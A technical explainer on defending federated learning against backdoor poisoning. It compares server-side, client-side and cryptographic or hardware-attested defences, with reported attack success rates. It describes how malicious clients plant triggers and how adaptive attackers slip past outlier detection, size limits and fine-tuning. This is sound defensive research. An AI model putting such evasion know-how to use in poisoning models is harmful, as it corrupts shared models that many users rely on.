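Searching for triggers takes a lot of computation, because each step of the search runs pictures forward and backward through the model. Suppose a phone has 200 pictures and normally takes 20 training steps in a round. If each search needs 100 steps, ten searches take 1,000 steps before hardening begins. FLIP stores the results to save time in later rounds, but this doesn't help a phone that takes part only once. Hardening then adds 64 altered pictures to each batch, which roughly doubles the work. Neither FLIP nor client-side patching has published running times, although Molina-Coronado describes patching as lightweight.

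Fed-CBE requires the client to keep earlier local models and run them alongside the current one, but a phone taking part for the first time has none.

Lockdown is better suited to weak devices. Each client exchanges a quarter of the weights, which cuts the data sent and received from about 52 to 13 megabytes per client per round in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The finished model is also a quarter of the original size. But training may not become four times as fast, because ordinary chips often take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

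### Which defences need individual updates?

FLIP should work with secure aggregation, because the server only has to add up the updates. The same applies to client-side patching and apparently to Fed-CBE, since the clients run the entire defense. FLPurifier adjusts the weight of each classifier in the average, so the server probably needs to receive the classifiers individually.

Lockdown's server receives each client's update and mask separately. In principle, secure aggregation could hide them, because the server needs only the sum of the updates and the number of masks that include each weight. But a malicious client could then add 20 to a weight's count instead of 1, and the server would receive only the total. The protocol would need a way to prove that each client adds either 0 or 1 to each count.

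Access to individual updates also helps the server defend against clients that enlarge their updates. When Huang and colleagues tested this attack against Lockdown combined with a server-enforced limit on the size of each update, the attack success rate was 3.2%.

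## What can the server do with the updates alone?

Limiting the size of each update is one of several defences that a server can run without seeing any data or relying on the clients to cooperate. A defender who uses ABL looks for unusual examples, but a server that receives only updates has to look for unusual clients, or combine the updates so that no small group of clients can change the model much.

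### Limiting the size of updates and adding noise

The server measures the size of an update as the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the size is above a limit M, the server scales down the whole update until its size is M. After averaging the updates, it adds a small random number to each weight to mask whatever is left of a malicious contribution.

For example, the update (3, 4) has a length of 5, so a limit of 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). In the earlier three-client example, client A sent an update of +17.60 to move the shared weight to 3.00. A limit of 1 cuts this update to +1.00, and the shared weight ends at 1.34, the same value as if A had been honest.

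Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a length limit but doesn't change its direction, so it can't stop an attack that works with small updates. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) reports a test of clipping and added noise on Fashion-MNIST, with a tenth of the clients malicious. The limit of 4 was strict, since honest updates had a length of about 6, but the malicious clients knew the limit and stayed within it. The attack success rate was 100% with or without clipping and noise. Five times as much noise made training unstable.

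### Dropping updates that stand out

The server can also compare the directions of the updates. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite ways.

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | 4.1 | 0.47 |
| B | (4, 1) | 4.1 | 1.00 |
| C | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 1.00 |
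| D | (8, 1) | 8.1 | 0.99 |

A size limit can't separate A from B, because their updates are equally long. But the updates from B, C and D point in similar directions, while A's points in a different one, so the server drops A.

The best-known defence that uses only the updates is FLAME (2022). According to *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), FLAME groups the updates by cosine similarity and discards those outside the main group. It then shortens any remaining updates longer than the median to the median length and adds noise to the result.

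Abacha and colleagues tested FLAME with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and heterogeneous data. FLAME kept the attack success rate at about 2% or less on four datasets, but it also rejected about 32% of the honest clients, or five of the 16 in a typical round. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.3%, compared with 90.1% for plain averaging. The share of honest clients rejected was almost the same on all four datasets, so the rejections may be due as much to FLAME's grouping rule as to the clients' data.

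### Reversing the step where clients disagree

Ozdayi and colleagues' own defence, the robust learning rate, doesn't reject any client. For each weight, the server counts how many clients want to raise it and how many want to lower it. If the difference is at least a threshold θ, the server applies the average update as usual. Otherwise it applies the average update with the opposite sign:

new weight = old weight + s · (average update), where s = +1 if |clients raising it − clients lowering it| ≥ θ, and s = −1 otherwise

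In the invented example below, two of ten clients are malicious and θ is 4.

| What the weight helps to recognise | Clients raising it | Clients lowering it | Average update | Change by the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 9 | 1 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| The corner patch | 6 | 4 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| A rare kind of truck | 4 | 6 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

Honest clients' data doesn't push the corner-patch weight in any consistent direction, so they split four to four. The two malicious clients send large enough updates to make the average positive, but they can't produce a clear majority, so the server moves the weight away from the backdoor. Like the robust learning rate, ABL's isolation loss switches between descent and ascent, but it does so for each example rather than for each weight.

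With evenly distributed data, this rule cut the attack success rate on Fashion-MNIST from 100% to 0%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.9%. On CIFAR-10, where the trigger was meant to make the model label dogs as horses, the success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.0%. A model trained without an attack made the same mistake 6.6% of the time, so little of the backdoor was left. Because the rule slows training, Ozdayi and colleagues suggest starting with ordinary averaging and switching to the rule when training is nearly finished. As in ABL, the model would learn the backdoor first, and the rule would remove it late in training.

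As the third row of the table shows, the server reverses a useful step if honest clients disagree about a weight because their data differs. The proof that training converges assumes that each weight has a probability below 0.25 of missing the threshold, which may not hold when clients have very different data. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, tested the rule on CIFAR-100 with very uneven data. Clean accuracy averaged 2.5% over three attacks, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

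### Shadow learning: a second model for long training

When federated training never stops, even small malicious effects that get past a defence accumulate. Wang and colleagues tested existing defences, including FLAME and clipping with noise, on EMNIST with 15% to 45% of the clients malicious. After 1,200 rounds, the attack success rate was above 98% against every one of them.

Shadow learning, their alternative, trains two models:

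- The **backbone model** learns from all the clients in every round. It becomes accurate, but it also learns the backdoor.
- The **shadow model** learns only from clients that pass a filter, and the server stops training it before it has time to learn the backdoor from any malicious clients that slipped through. When the data changes, the server starts a new shadow model from scratch.

If the target class is "bird", the server uses the backbone model's prediction unless that prediction is "bird", in which case it uses the shadow model's instead. An ordinary truck never reaches the shadow model, but a truck with the corner patch does because the backbone model predicts "bird", and the shadow model should classify it correctly as a truck. This keeps most of what the backbone model has learned from earlier data, while the short-lived shadow model only has to handle one class.

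The filter needs each client to send not only its update but also the average of the features that the backbone model computes for its "bird" pictures. The server then looks for clients with unusual averages. If the server doesn't know the target class, it can train a shadow model for each class it suspects. This worked well when the server could rule out at least one of the ten digits as the target, and somewhat less well when it couldn't.

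On EMNIST, shadow learning kept the attack success rate between 0.7% and 5.0%, depending on the share of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, the rate was between 1.4% and 18.7%, while with the other defences it was at least 75%. With heterogeneous EMNIST data, the rate was between 3.1% and 11.1%. But when clients sent one average over all their pictures, instead of only those of the target class, the rate rose to between 57% and 74% because honest clients' averages differed so much.

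These results apply only to malicious clients that poison their data but otherwise follow the rules. A malicious client could otherwise report a made-up average, so Wang and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could enforce the rules.

### MASA: unlearning clean pictures to expose a backdoor

MASA, a method by Xu and colleagues, uses unlearning on the server. The server makes a copy of each client's model unlearn clean pictures, and observes how quickly each copy gets worse. It can't make the models unlearn suspicious examples, as ABL does, because it doesn't have any.

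MASA needs a small set of clean pictures similar to those the clients train on. In the main experiments, the server had 500 pictures from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or 1% of the training data. Each round then has five steps:

1. **Rebuild the models.** The server adds each client's update to the previous shared model, which gives the client's model after local training.
2. **Mix in the average.** It replaces 30% of each client's update with 30% of the average update. A client without birds has a model that knows little about them, so it would otherwise react differently when it unlearns pictures of birds.
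3. **Unlearn.** It runs gradient ascent on the clean pictures for five epochs, separately for each model, and adds up the losses along the way.
4. **Compare.** It drops the clients whose total loss is unusually high.
5. **Average.** It discards the damaged copies and averages the original updates of the remaining clients.

Xu and colleagues first observed the effect in a federation of six clients, two of them malicious. During unlearning, the loss of the two malicious models rose much more than that of the other four. They suggest that some weights in a backdoored model respond mainly to the trigger and do little when the input is clean. Gradient ascent on clean pictures would then act mostly on the remaining weights, and the model would lose its ordinary abilities faster. This is only an intuition, and it isn't obvious why weights that hardly react to clean pictures should make the others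 easier to damage.

| | ABL | MASA |
|---|---|---|
| Examples used for gradient ascent | Training examples suspected of being poisoned | Clean pictures held by the server |
| Model that changes | The model in training | A temporary copy of each client's model |
| Sign of an attack | Loss falls unusually fast during learning | Loss rises unusually far during unlearning |
| What ascent does | Removes the backdoor | Shows which client to exclude |

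ABL's gradient ascent can lower accuracy or shift the trigger to another class. MASA avoids this problem because any damage is to a copy that the server throws away. But MASA doesn't repair any model, so if it misses a malicious client, that client's backdoor goes into the shared model in full.

### How well does MASA recognise malicious models?

With evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data and 20 clients, four of them malicious, MASA kept the attack success rate to an average of 0.9% across three attacks. The model correctly labelled 88.7% of the pictures with the trigger, compared with 89.0% for an ideal defence that already knows which clients are malicious. Without an attack, MASA lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

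Very uneven CIFAR-100 data was a harder test. Here the model still gave 50.3% of the pictures with the trigger their correct label, with a clean accuracy of 56.2%. None of the four other defences in this test averaged more than 14% on pictures with the trigger, going by the individual results. (Some of the printed averages are higher, but they don't match those results.)

MASA also worked when up to 45% of clients were malicious, and when the server picked 20 out of 100 clients in each round. On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, it kept 98.5% of the honest updates and let through 6.8% of the malicious ones, compared with 12.5% without the mixing step.

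The number of clean pictures matters much more when the clients' data is uneven. With evenly distributed data, 50 pictures were enough to keep the attack success rate at 1.2%. With uneven data, the rate was 0.8% with 500 pictures, 6.8% with 125, 60.4% with 100 and 99.99% with 50. The pictures don't have to be real, since MASA worked about as well with 500 pictures from a generative model.

To decide which losses are unusually high, the server computes a score for each client:

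score = (client's total loss − median loss) / standard deviation of all the losses

It drops every client with a score of 1 or more. Raising this threshold to 1.5 let through 72% of the malicious updates in the uneven CIFAR-10 tests, and lowering it to 0.5 rejected 11% of the honest ones.

Using the median instead of the mean is sensible because a few very high losses hardly move it, but those losses do increase the standard deviation. The table shows two invented cases with three honest and two malicious clients.

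| Client | Loss, case 1 | Score, case 1 | Loss, case 2 | Score, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 | −0.16 | 40 | −0.01 |
| Honest | 42 | −0.08 | 42 | −0.01 |
| Honest | 44 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| Malicious | 90 | 1.87 | 90 | 0.12 |
| Malicious | 94 | 2.04 | 1,000 | 2.52 |

In the second case, one extreme loss makes the other malicious client look normal. The score also flags some honest clients when there is no attack. If their losses follow a bell curve, about 16% of them will score above 1. The small drop in accuracy without an attack suggests that this does little harm when clients have similar data, but it could do more harm if the same unusual client is excluded round after round.

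Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know which defence the server uses, so their tests don't show how MASA would perform against an attacker who does. Fenaux and colleagues have designed an attack on MASA and expect it to work, but they haven't tested it.

The server does the extra computation. Unlearning 500 pictures for five epochs on 20 models means processing 50,000 pictures per round, as many as in one full epoch on CIFAR-10. This total grows with the number of clients, though the server can process the models in parallel.

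### FedSurrogate: comparing only some layers

FedSurrogate is a recent defence by Abacha and colleagues, designed to reject fewer honest clients. It relies on the observation that backdoor attacks tend to change a few layers of the network much more than the rest. If the server compares whole updates, millions of ordinary weights can hide this difference.

In each round, FedSurrogate finds the five layers on which the clients' updates disagree most and groups the clients by these layers alone. A second check uses a score that builds up over many rounds, so that an honest client that looked odd once can return to the trusted group. (The paper says that honest clients have high scores, but its rule removes clients with unusually high scores and readmits those with low ones. One of the two must be a mistake.)

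If a client fails both checks, the server keeps its update but replaces the five suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client, and gives the repaired update 30% of the normal weight in the average. This lets the rest of the client's update still contribute to the model.

| Result on heterogeneous data, averaged over three attacks | Plain averaging | FLAME | FedSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
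| CIFAR-10: attack success | 81.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | 90.1% | 83.3% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100: attack success | 76.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | 69.8% | 56.8% | 66.7% |

In the main tests on four datasets, no attack succeeded against FedSurrogate more than 2.1% of the time. FedSurrogate wrongly flagged 1% to 9% of honest clients, far fewer than FLAME did. Abacha and colleagues report that accuracy stays within 3 percentage points of plain averaging, though the average gap on CIFAR-100 is slightly larger, at 3.07 points. Even attackers who knew the defence succeeded at most 2.5% of the time.

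The malicious clients in these tests trained for five epochs per round and the honest ones for two, which may have made the malicious updates easier to recognise. FedSurrogate also needs well over half of the clients to be honest. The attack success rate stayed below 2% when up to 35% of clients were malicious, but rose to 15% when 40% were and to 75% when 45% were. Abacha and colleagues didn't compare FedSurrogate with MASA, so it isn't clear which works better.

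### Different defences stop different attacks

Fenaux and colleagues argue that each of these kinds of method leaves a gap if the server uses it alone. They sort attacks by how far the malicious updates deviate from the honest ones. Outlier detection and size limits work best against large deviations. An attack with a small deviation gets past them, but its backdoor is weaker, and the server can often remove it by fine-tuning the combined model on clean data.

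Suppose an outlier detector rejects every deviation above 5, and fine-tuning removes any backdoor from a deviation below 3. Against the detector alone, an attacker can use any deviation up to 5, and against fine-tuning alone, any deviation above 3. If the server uses both, only deviations between 3 and 5 still work, and if the detector instead rejected everything above 2, none would.

The attacker in this test knows the defence and the honest clients' updates, and adjusts the malicious updates accordingly. The table shows how many of the 20 clients this attacker needed to control on CIFAR-10, with at most eight allowed. Multi-Metrics ranks updates by three measures of distance. Median-of-means averages the updates within small groups of clients, then takes the median of those averages. Fine-tuning used 2,000 clean pictures.

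| Defence | Malicious clients needed | With fine-tuning added | Attack success with fine-tuning | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

Fine-tuning alone also failed against one malicious client. Three of the combinations withstood eight malicious clients, and Fenaux and colleagues call them "undefeated". But they seem to count a defence as broken only when the attack succeeds more than half the time. When Multi-Metrics was combined with fine-tuning, the trigger still worked on more than a third of the pictures.

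The three successful combinations also reduced accuracy, by between five and ten percentage points from the 84.6% that an undefended model reached under the same attack. Fine-tuning didn't help median-of-means, so combining two kinds of defence isn't always enough. The test is deliberately pessimistic, because real attackers rarely know the honest clients' updates. Against ordinary attacks, nearly all the success rates were below 4.1%.

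### Unusual clients and malicious clients

In the four-client example, client A could be an attacker or the only client with pictures of birds. Either way, its update would be (1, 4) and the server would drop it. Outlier detection measures only how unusual an update is, so the server has to guess the reason.

A server that judges clients by their updates can exclude honest ones by mistake. A hospital that treats a rare disease may send unusual updates in every round. If the server keeps dropping them, the shared model won't learn to recognise that disease, even though that may be why the hospital joined. In Abacha and colleagues' tests, a defence called Snowball rejected 88% of the honest clients, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell to 54.9%.

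The server can also mistakenly accept malicious updates. Xu and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to one another. When CIFAR-100 data was evenly distributed across clients, Multi-Krum kept the attack success rate of a simple patch below 1%. When the data was very uneven, the model correctly labeled only 0.4% of the patched pictures. Malicious clients all teach the model the same backdoor, so their updates may be more alike than those of honest clients with different data.

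MASA's mixing step and FedSurrogate's long-term scores both reduce this confusion, but neither removes it.

### When every client has some of the poison

As with FreqFed, comparing updates doesn't help when a malicious supplier has given poisoned data to every client. Under the robust learning rate, the clients would agree on the corner-patch weight, so the server would apply the step as usual. In MASA, every model would contain the backdoor, and the median loss would rise along with the others.

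Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't rely on comparing clients, so it could still weaken such a backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues didn't test this case.

### What is left under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, which most of these defences need.

| Defence | What it needs from each client | Can it work with sums alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Nothing extra | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing extra | Yes |
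| Size limit | The length of the update | Yes, if clients can prove that they respect the limit |
| Robust learning rate | The direction of change for each weight | In principle, if the protocol also adds up the directions |
| FLAME, FedSurrogate and MASA | The whole update | Not in their present form |

In its published form, shadow learning also needs access to individual updates. For size limits, Fenaux and colleagues point to cryptographic proofs that an update is within the limit, which reveal nothing else about it. The robust learning rate and Lockdown would need similar proofs for their counts.

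A server with secure aggregation could therefore combine a size limit with fine-tuning. But this was one of the combinations that failed in Fenaux and colleagues' tests, where four malicious clients out of 20 were enough to break it.

Xu and colleagues also suggest letting the clients do the unlearning in MASA. The server would then no longer need its own clean pictures, but it would need a way to verify that each client had done the unlearning.

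## Could local training be verified without exposing the data?

A client can prove some facts about its work without showing the server its examples. The simplest proofs show only that the update stays within a limit. Trusted hardware can show which program the client ran, and a zero-knowledge proof of training can also show that the program ran on data the client had committed to beforehand. But none of these methods shows that the data is clean.

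### Proving that an update is small

Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure a single update, so it can't shorten one that is too long. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, have each client prove that its update respects the limit. The client first sends a commitment to each number in the update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because the server can't read the number and the client can't change it later. For a number w and a secret mask r,

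commitment = gʷ · hʳ

where g and h are public. The arithmetic wraps around at a huge limit, so nobody can work back from the result to w. Multiplying two commitments adds up the numbers inside them.

| | Number | Mask | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 3 | 5 | g³ · h⁵ |
| Client B | 4 | 6 | g⁴ · h⁶ |
| Product | 7 | 11 | g⁷ · h¹¹ |

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the two masks, 11, but not the individual masks. The server divides the product by h¹¹ to get g⁷, then tries small exponents until it finds 7.

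The client also sends a zero-knowledge range proof, which shows the server that each committed number lies within a set range and reveals nothing else. To limit the length of the whole update, the client also commits to the squares of the numbers and proves that their sum is less than the square of the limit. It still has to prove that each number is small, because the arithmetic wraps around and the square of a large number can count as small. For example, if the arithmetic wrapped around at 100, a change of 10 would have a square of 100, which would count as 0. If a proof fails, the server discards the update.

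These proofs take a lot of computation and bandwidth. For an update of 262,000 numbers, a client with 16 processor cores needed 157 seconds to prove that the update was within the length limit, and one with two cores needed 514 seconds. The client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without the protocol, and the server spent about 20 seconds checking each client.

If the limit applies to each number separately, the server can save time by checking a random sample. It chooses the sample after the client has committed to its numbers, so the client can't know which ones to leave honest. If 0.5% of the numbers break the limit, the chance that 3,700 random checks miss all of them is about 0.995³⁷⁰⁰, or one in 100 million. Sampling cut the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds. With sampling, the largest model tested, a text generator with 818,000 weights, took 1,114 seconds per round, compared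 with 881 seconds for secure aggregation alone. However, sampling could miss an attack that needs to change only a few weights.

### What a small update can still do

Lycklama and colleagues found that limiting the length of updates stops an attacker who takes part only once and relies on a huge update. Even when an attacker had one client in every round and tried to make the model misclassify common pictures, such as ordinary sevens, the limit kept the attack's success rate below 10%.

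When the attacker instead targeted rare pictures, such as sevens written in the European style, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. A similar attack on CIFAR-10 reached 50% after 500. Honest clients have few such pictures, so their training doesn't undo the attack. A trigger has the same effect, because it turns a common picture into a rare one. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to the common pictures, the attack on them succeeded too. The corner patch is this kind of trigger, so a range proof offers little protection against a client that can attack in every round.

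*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server enforce other rules besides a size limit. Each client splits its update, and a proof that it follows the rules, into shares and sends one share to each of the other clients, which check the proof together. To split a secret value of 5, for example, a client could draw the line 5 + 2x and hand out its heights at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 7, 9, 11 and 13. One height reveals nothing about the secret, but two are enough to find it, and the extra ones let the server correct a false share. Each client then adds up its shares of all the valid updates, so the server can recover only the sum of those updates.

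EIFFeL works if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a round of training on MNIST took 2.4 seconds. The rule for checking an update can be any public formula that the clients can calculate from the update. But ABL's isolation step depends on the training examples, which aren't in the update.

Newer protocols mainly make such checks more efficient or more robust. *Armadillo* (2025) adds size limits to secure aggregation with a single server. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) ties each commitment to a particular round so a client can't reuse an old one. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) avoids a separate range proof for each weight. The client multiplies its whole update by a random challenge, adds a blinding term, and sends the result,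 in which no number may exceed a set limit. All three still check only the update, so they don't verify how the client produced it.

### Proving which program ran

Many processors have a trusted execution environment, which can run a program in an enclave, an area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The hardware can also produce a signed report of what ran there. This is remote attestation, and a server could use it to make clients run ABL:

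1. The server chooses a training program that includes ABL and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. In each round, it sends the client the shared model and a random number that it uses only once.
3. The client's enclave runs the program on the client's examples.
4. The hardware signs a report with the program's hash, the update and the random number. The signing key stays inside the chip.
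5. The server checks the signature, compares the hash with its own, and checks the random number, so that the client can't reuse an old report.

The examples stay on the client's machine, and a client that skips ABL can't produce a valid report.

A small device may not be able to fit a whole training run into its enclave. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system that therefore leaves the training outside and puts only a recorder inside. Sentinel logs the order in which the training program executes its steps. It also makes the learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset read-only, and checks that only the proper training step changes the weights. The server compares the log with what an honest run would produce, and rejects the update if they differ.

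Sentinel slowed training by 9% to 20% on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. One epoch of training a small image classifier on 256 CIFAR-10 pictures took 18.2 seconds instead of 15.2. Memory use rose by less than 1%, and the server needed under 7 milliseconds to check a log. These overheads are far lower than RoFL's.

In simulations with 100 clients, targeted attacks succeeded between 8.4% and 70.5% of the time with plain averaging and 0% of the time with Sentinel. Zero is surprisingly low for CIFAR-10 models with an accuracy of about 65%, which should occasionally choose the target class by mistake, unless the test used very few pictures. The attacks either redirected the training program or replaced its results in memory, and Sentinel checks for both. It protects the dataset only from the moment the program loads it, so the log looks normal if the pictures already contain the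 trigger.

*Trustformer* (2025) proposes training language models entirely inside clients' enclaves, but its experiments only simulated the hardware, so they can't show how fast this would be.

Systems closer to real use mostly apply attestation to the server, so that clients can check it. This does not show whether a client trained honestly. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) has clients verify an enclave on the server before they trust its results. In *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated system for agriculture, the attestation report covers the cloud machine's operating system and the deployed program, and anyone can compare the program with its public source code. Google's production system for the Gboard keyboard, described earlier, also relies on trusted hardware on the server.

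### CrowdGuard: clients test one another's models

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) uses enclaves to let clients inspect one another's models without being able to copy them. Each client trains as usual and sends its encrypted model to an enclave on the server. That enclave sends all the models to enclaves on the clients, which test them on local data and vote on which look suspicious. The server combines the votes, removes the suspicious models and averages the rest.

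The clients have no pictures with the trigger to test the models on, but Rieger and colleagues argue that planting a backdoor also changes how the inner layers respond to clean pictures. For each layer, a client measures how far a model's output is from that of the previous shared model. It divides this distance by the same distance for its own model, which it assumes to be clean, and calls the ratio r. The score is

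score = (r − 1)², with a minus sign if r is below 1

Squaring makes large differences stand out, so a ratio of 1.1 gives a score of 0.01, while a ratio of 2 gives 1. The client then repeatedly splits off the smaller group of unusual models until statistical tests show no significant differences among the rest.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, nine of 20 clients were malicious. CrowdGuard detected all nine and rejected no honest client, even though the clients had very different data. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 0%, and clean accuracy was 62.0%, the same as without an attack. CrowdGuard also worked with 49 malicious clients out of 100. It failed only in the first round of training a new model, when it accepted every update, but the poisoned updates had no lasting effect that early.

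Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard mainly for organisations such as hospitals. Every client receives and tests every model, so the total work grows with the square of the number of clients. Testing 20 models took 29.5 seconds per client in an enclave, compared with 12.8 seconds on an ordinary graphics processor.

The CrowdGuard paper notes that attestation protects the other clients' models but doesn't guarantee honest votes, because a malicious client can give its enclave manipulated data. CrowdGuard therefore needs an honest majority. A malicious supplier who gave poisoned data to most of the clients would probably defeat it, since those clients would compare poisoned models with their own poisoned models.

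### Flaws, missing chips and manufacturers

Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware. Rieger and colleagues cite several attacks that extract data or cryptographic keys from enclaves through side channels, measurable side effects such as timing. They leave these attacks out of their analysis because countermeasures exist. A stolen signing key would be especially damaging for attested ABL, because a client could then run any program and sign a false report.

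A malicious client also physically has the chip, whereas Sentinel is meant to defend against a remote attacker who breaks into the software of someone else's device. Zhang, Jin and colleagues say that it doesn't directly defend against physical attacks, such as deliberately causing hardware faults or manipulating a sensor. An attacker could photograph a stop sign with a sticker on it, and the enclave would receive a genuine, unaltered picture.

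Some devices have no suitable hardware. Many phones have it, but according to Rieger and colleagues, manufacturers restrict who can install programs on it. A server that required attestation would have to exclude devices that couldn't provide it, and the shared model would learn less from their owners. If the server let those devices take part anyway, an attacker could use one of them.

The server also has to trust the chip manufacturer, which certifies the chips' keys. Ten banks that already use the same cloud provider may accept this, but organisations in countries that distrust each other's suppliers are less likely to.

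### Proving which data the program used

A zero-knowledge proof of training doesn't need special hardware. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines it clearly, although its own method covers decision trees and not neural networks. The client commits to a dataset and a model, and proves that running the training algorithm on that dataset produces that model. An honest client can always produce a valid proof. Any client that produces one must know a dataset and a model that results from training on it, and the server learns nothing else about either.

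In a federation, the client would commit to its data before the first round. In each round, the server would send the model and a random seed that fixes the order of the examples. The client would train, then send its update with a proof that it computed the update from the model, the seed and the committed data.

The difficulty is that the proof has to cover all the arithmetic of training.

| Method | What the client trains | Time to prove one training step |
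|---|---|---|
| zkDL | All 10 million weights of an eight-layer network, 64 examples per step | Under 1 second |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | LoRA matrices of rank 8 for a language model | 16.8 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | LoRA matrices of rank 16 | 31.2 seconds |

*zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first such system designed for deep learning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only the changes to the small added matrices. Even so, the client needs 24 to 38 gigabytes of memory, which rules out phones. Client C in the earlier example took 300 training steps per round, so at 16.8 seconds per step, its proofs would take 84 minutes. Checking the proofs is much faster. A laptop verified one step in 7.6 milliseconds and a complete training run in 181 milliseconds.

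A faster option is to let an auditor repeat the training, as in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). Training and auditing a simple model this way took 7 seconds, whereas another team had taken 72 seconds to train the model and prove the training. But the auditor has to see the data, which federated learning is meant to keep private.

ABL would add steps to the proof, because the client would also have to show that it had compared each loss with the threshold and isolated the right examples. With 200 pictures, it could prove that the two it isolated have losses at or below some cut-off and the other 198 have losses at or above it, without proving that it had sorted all 200.

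In *ZKP-FedEval*, Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025) built a related proof that lets a client show its local loss is below a threshold without revealing the loss. They tested it on small networks for recognising digits and people's movements. Such a proof would stop a client from inventing a loss, but the client could still choose easy examples unless it had committed to its data first.

### What would verified ABL secure?

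If every client had to prove that it ran ABL, a malicious client could no longer skip the defence, enlarge its update or write the weights by hand. It could only choose its data, like a malicious data supplier. This would help, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that controlling training makes an attacker much stronger. However, a limit on update size already removes much of this advantage. Lycklama and colleagues found that under such a limit, manipulating updates worked only somewhat better than training on poisoned data.

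The malicious client would still have more freedom than the attacker ABL was designed for, because it can choose its whole dataset. Suppose it poisons 180 of its 200 pictures. ABL isolates two, and even if both are poisoned, the other 178 poisoned pictures have a combined weight of 178/198, or 0.90, in the unlearning formula, against 1 for the isolated pair. The pull towards forgetting the trigger is therefore only slightly stronger than the pull towards keeping it. With only ten poisoned pictures, the combined weight of those left outside the isolated pair was 0.04.

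The attacker could also make the isolation step pick the wrong pictures. At an isolation rate of 1%, it needs just two clean pictures that the model fits better than the poisoned ones, and ABL will isolate those instead. It can test datasets on its own copy of the program until one works. Requiring clients to commit to their data before training starts would make this harder, because the attacker couldn't adjust its data to the shared model in each round. It would also prevent a client from starting with clean data and adding the poison later, but it would stop honest clients from adding new data too.

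For an honest client, verification changes nothing about how well ABL works on a small dataset.

ABL could again use a large dataset if training moved into trusted hardware on the server. In principle, an approved program in Google's Gboard system could run ABL on all the phones' examples together and release only the finished model. A malicious phone could then contribute poisoned examples but not interfere with training, which is the situation Li and colleagues assumed. Nobody appears to have tested this. The examples would also have to leave the phones, and a flaw in the server's hardware could expose everyone's data at once.
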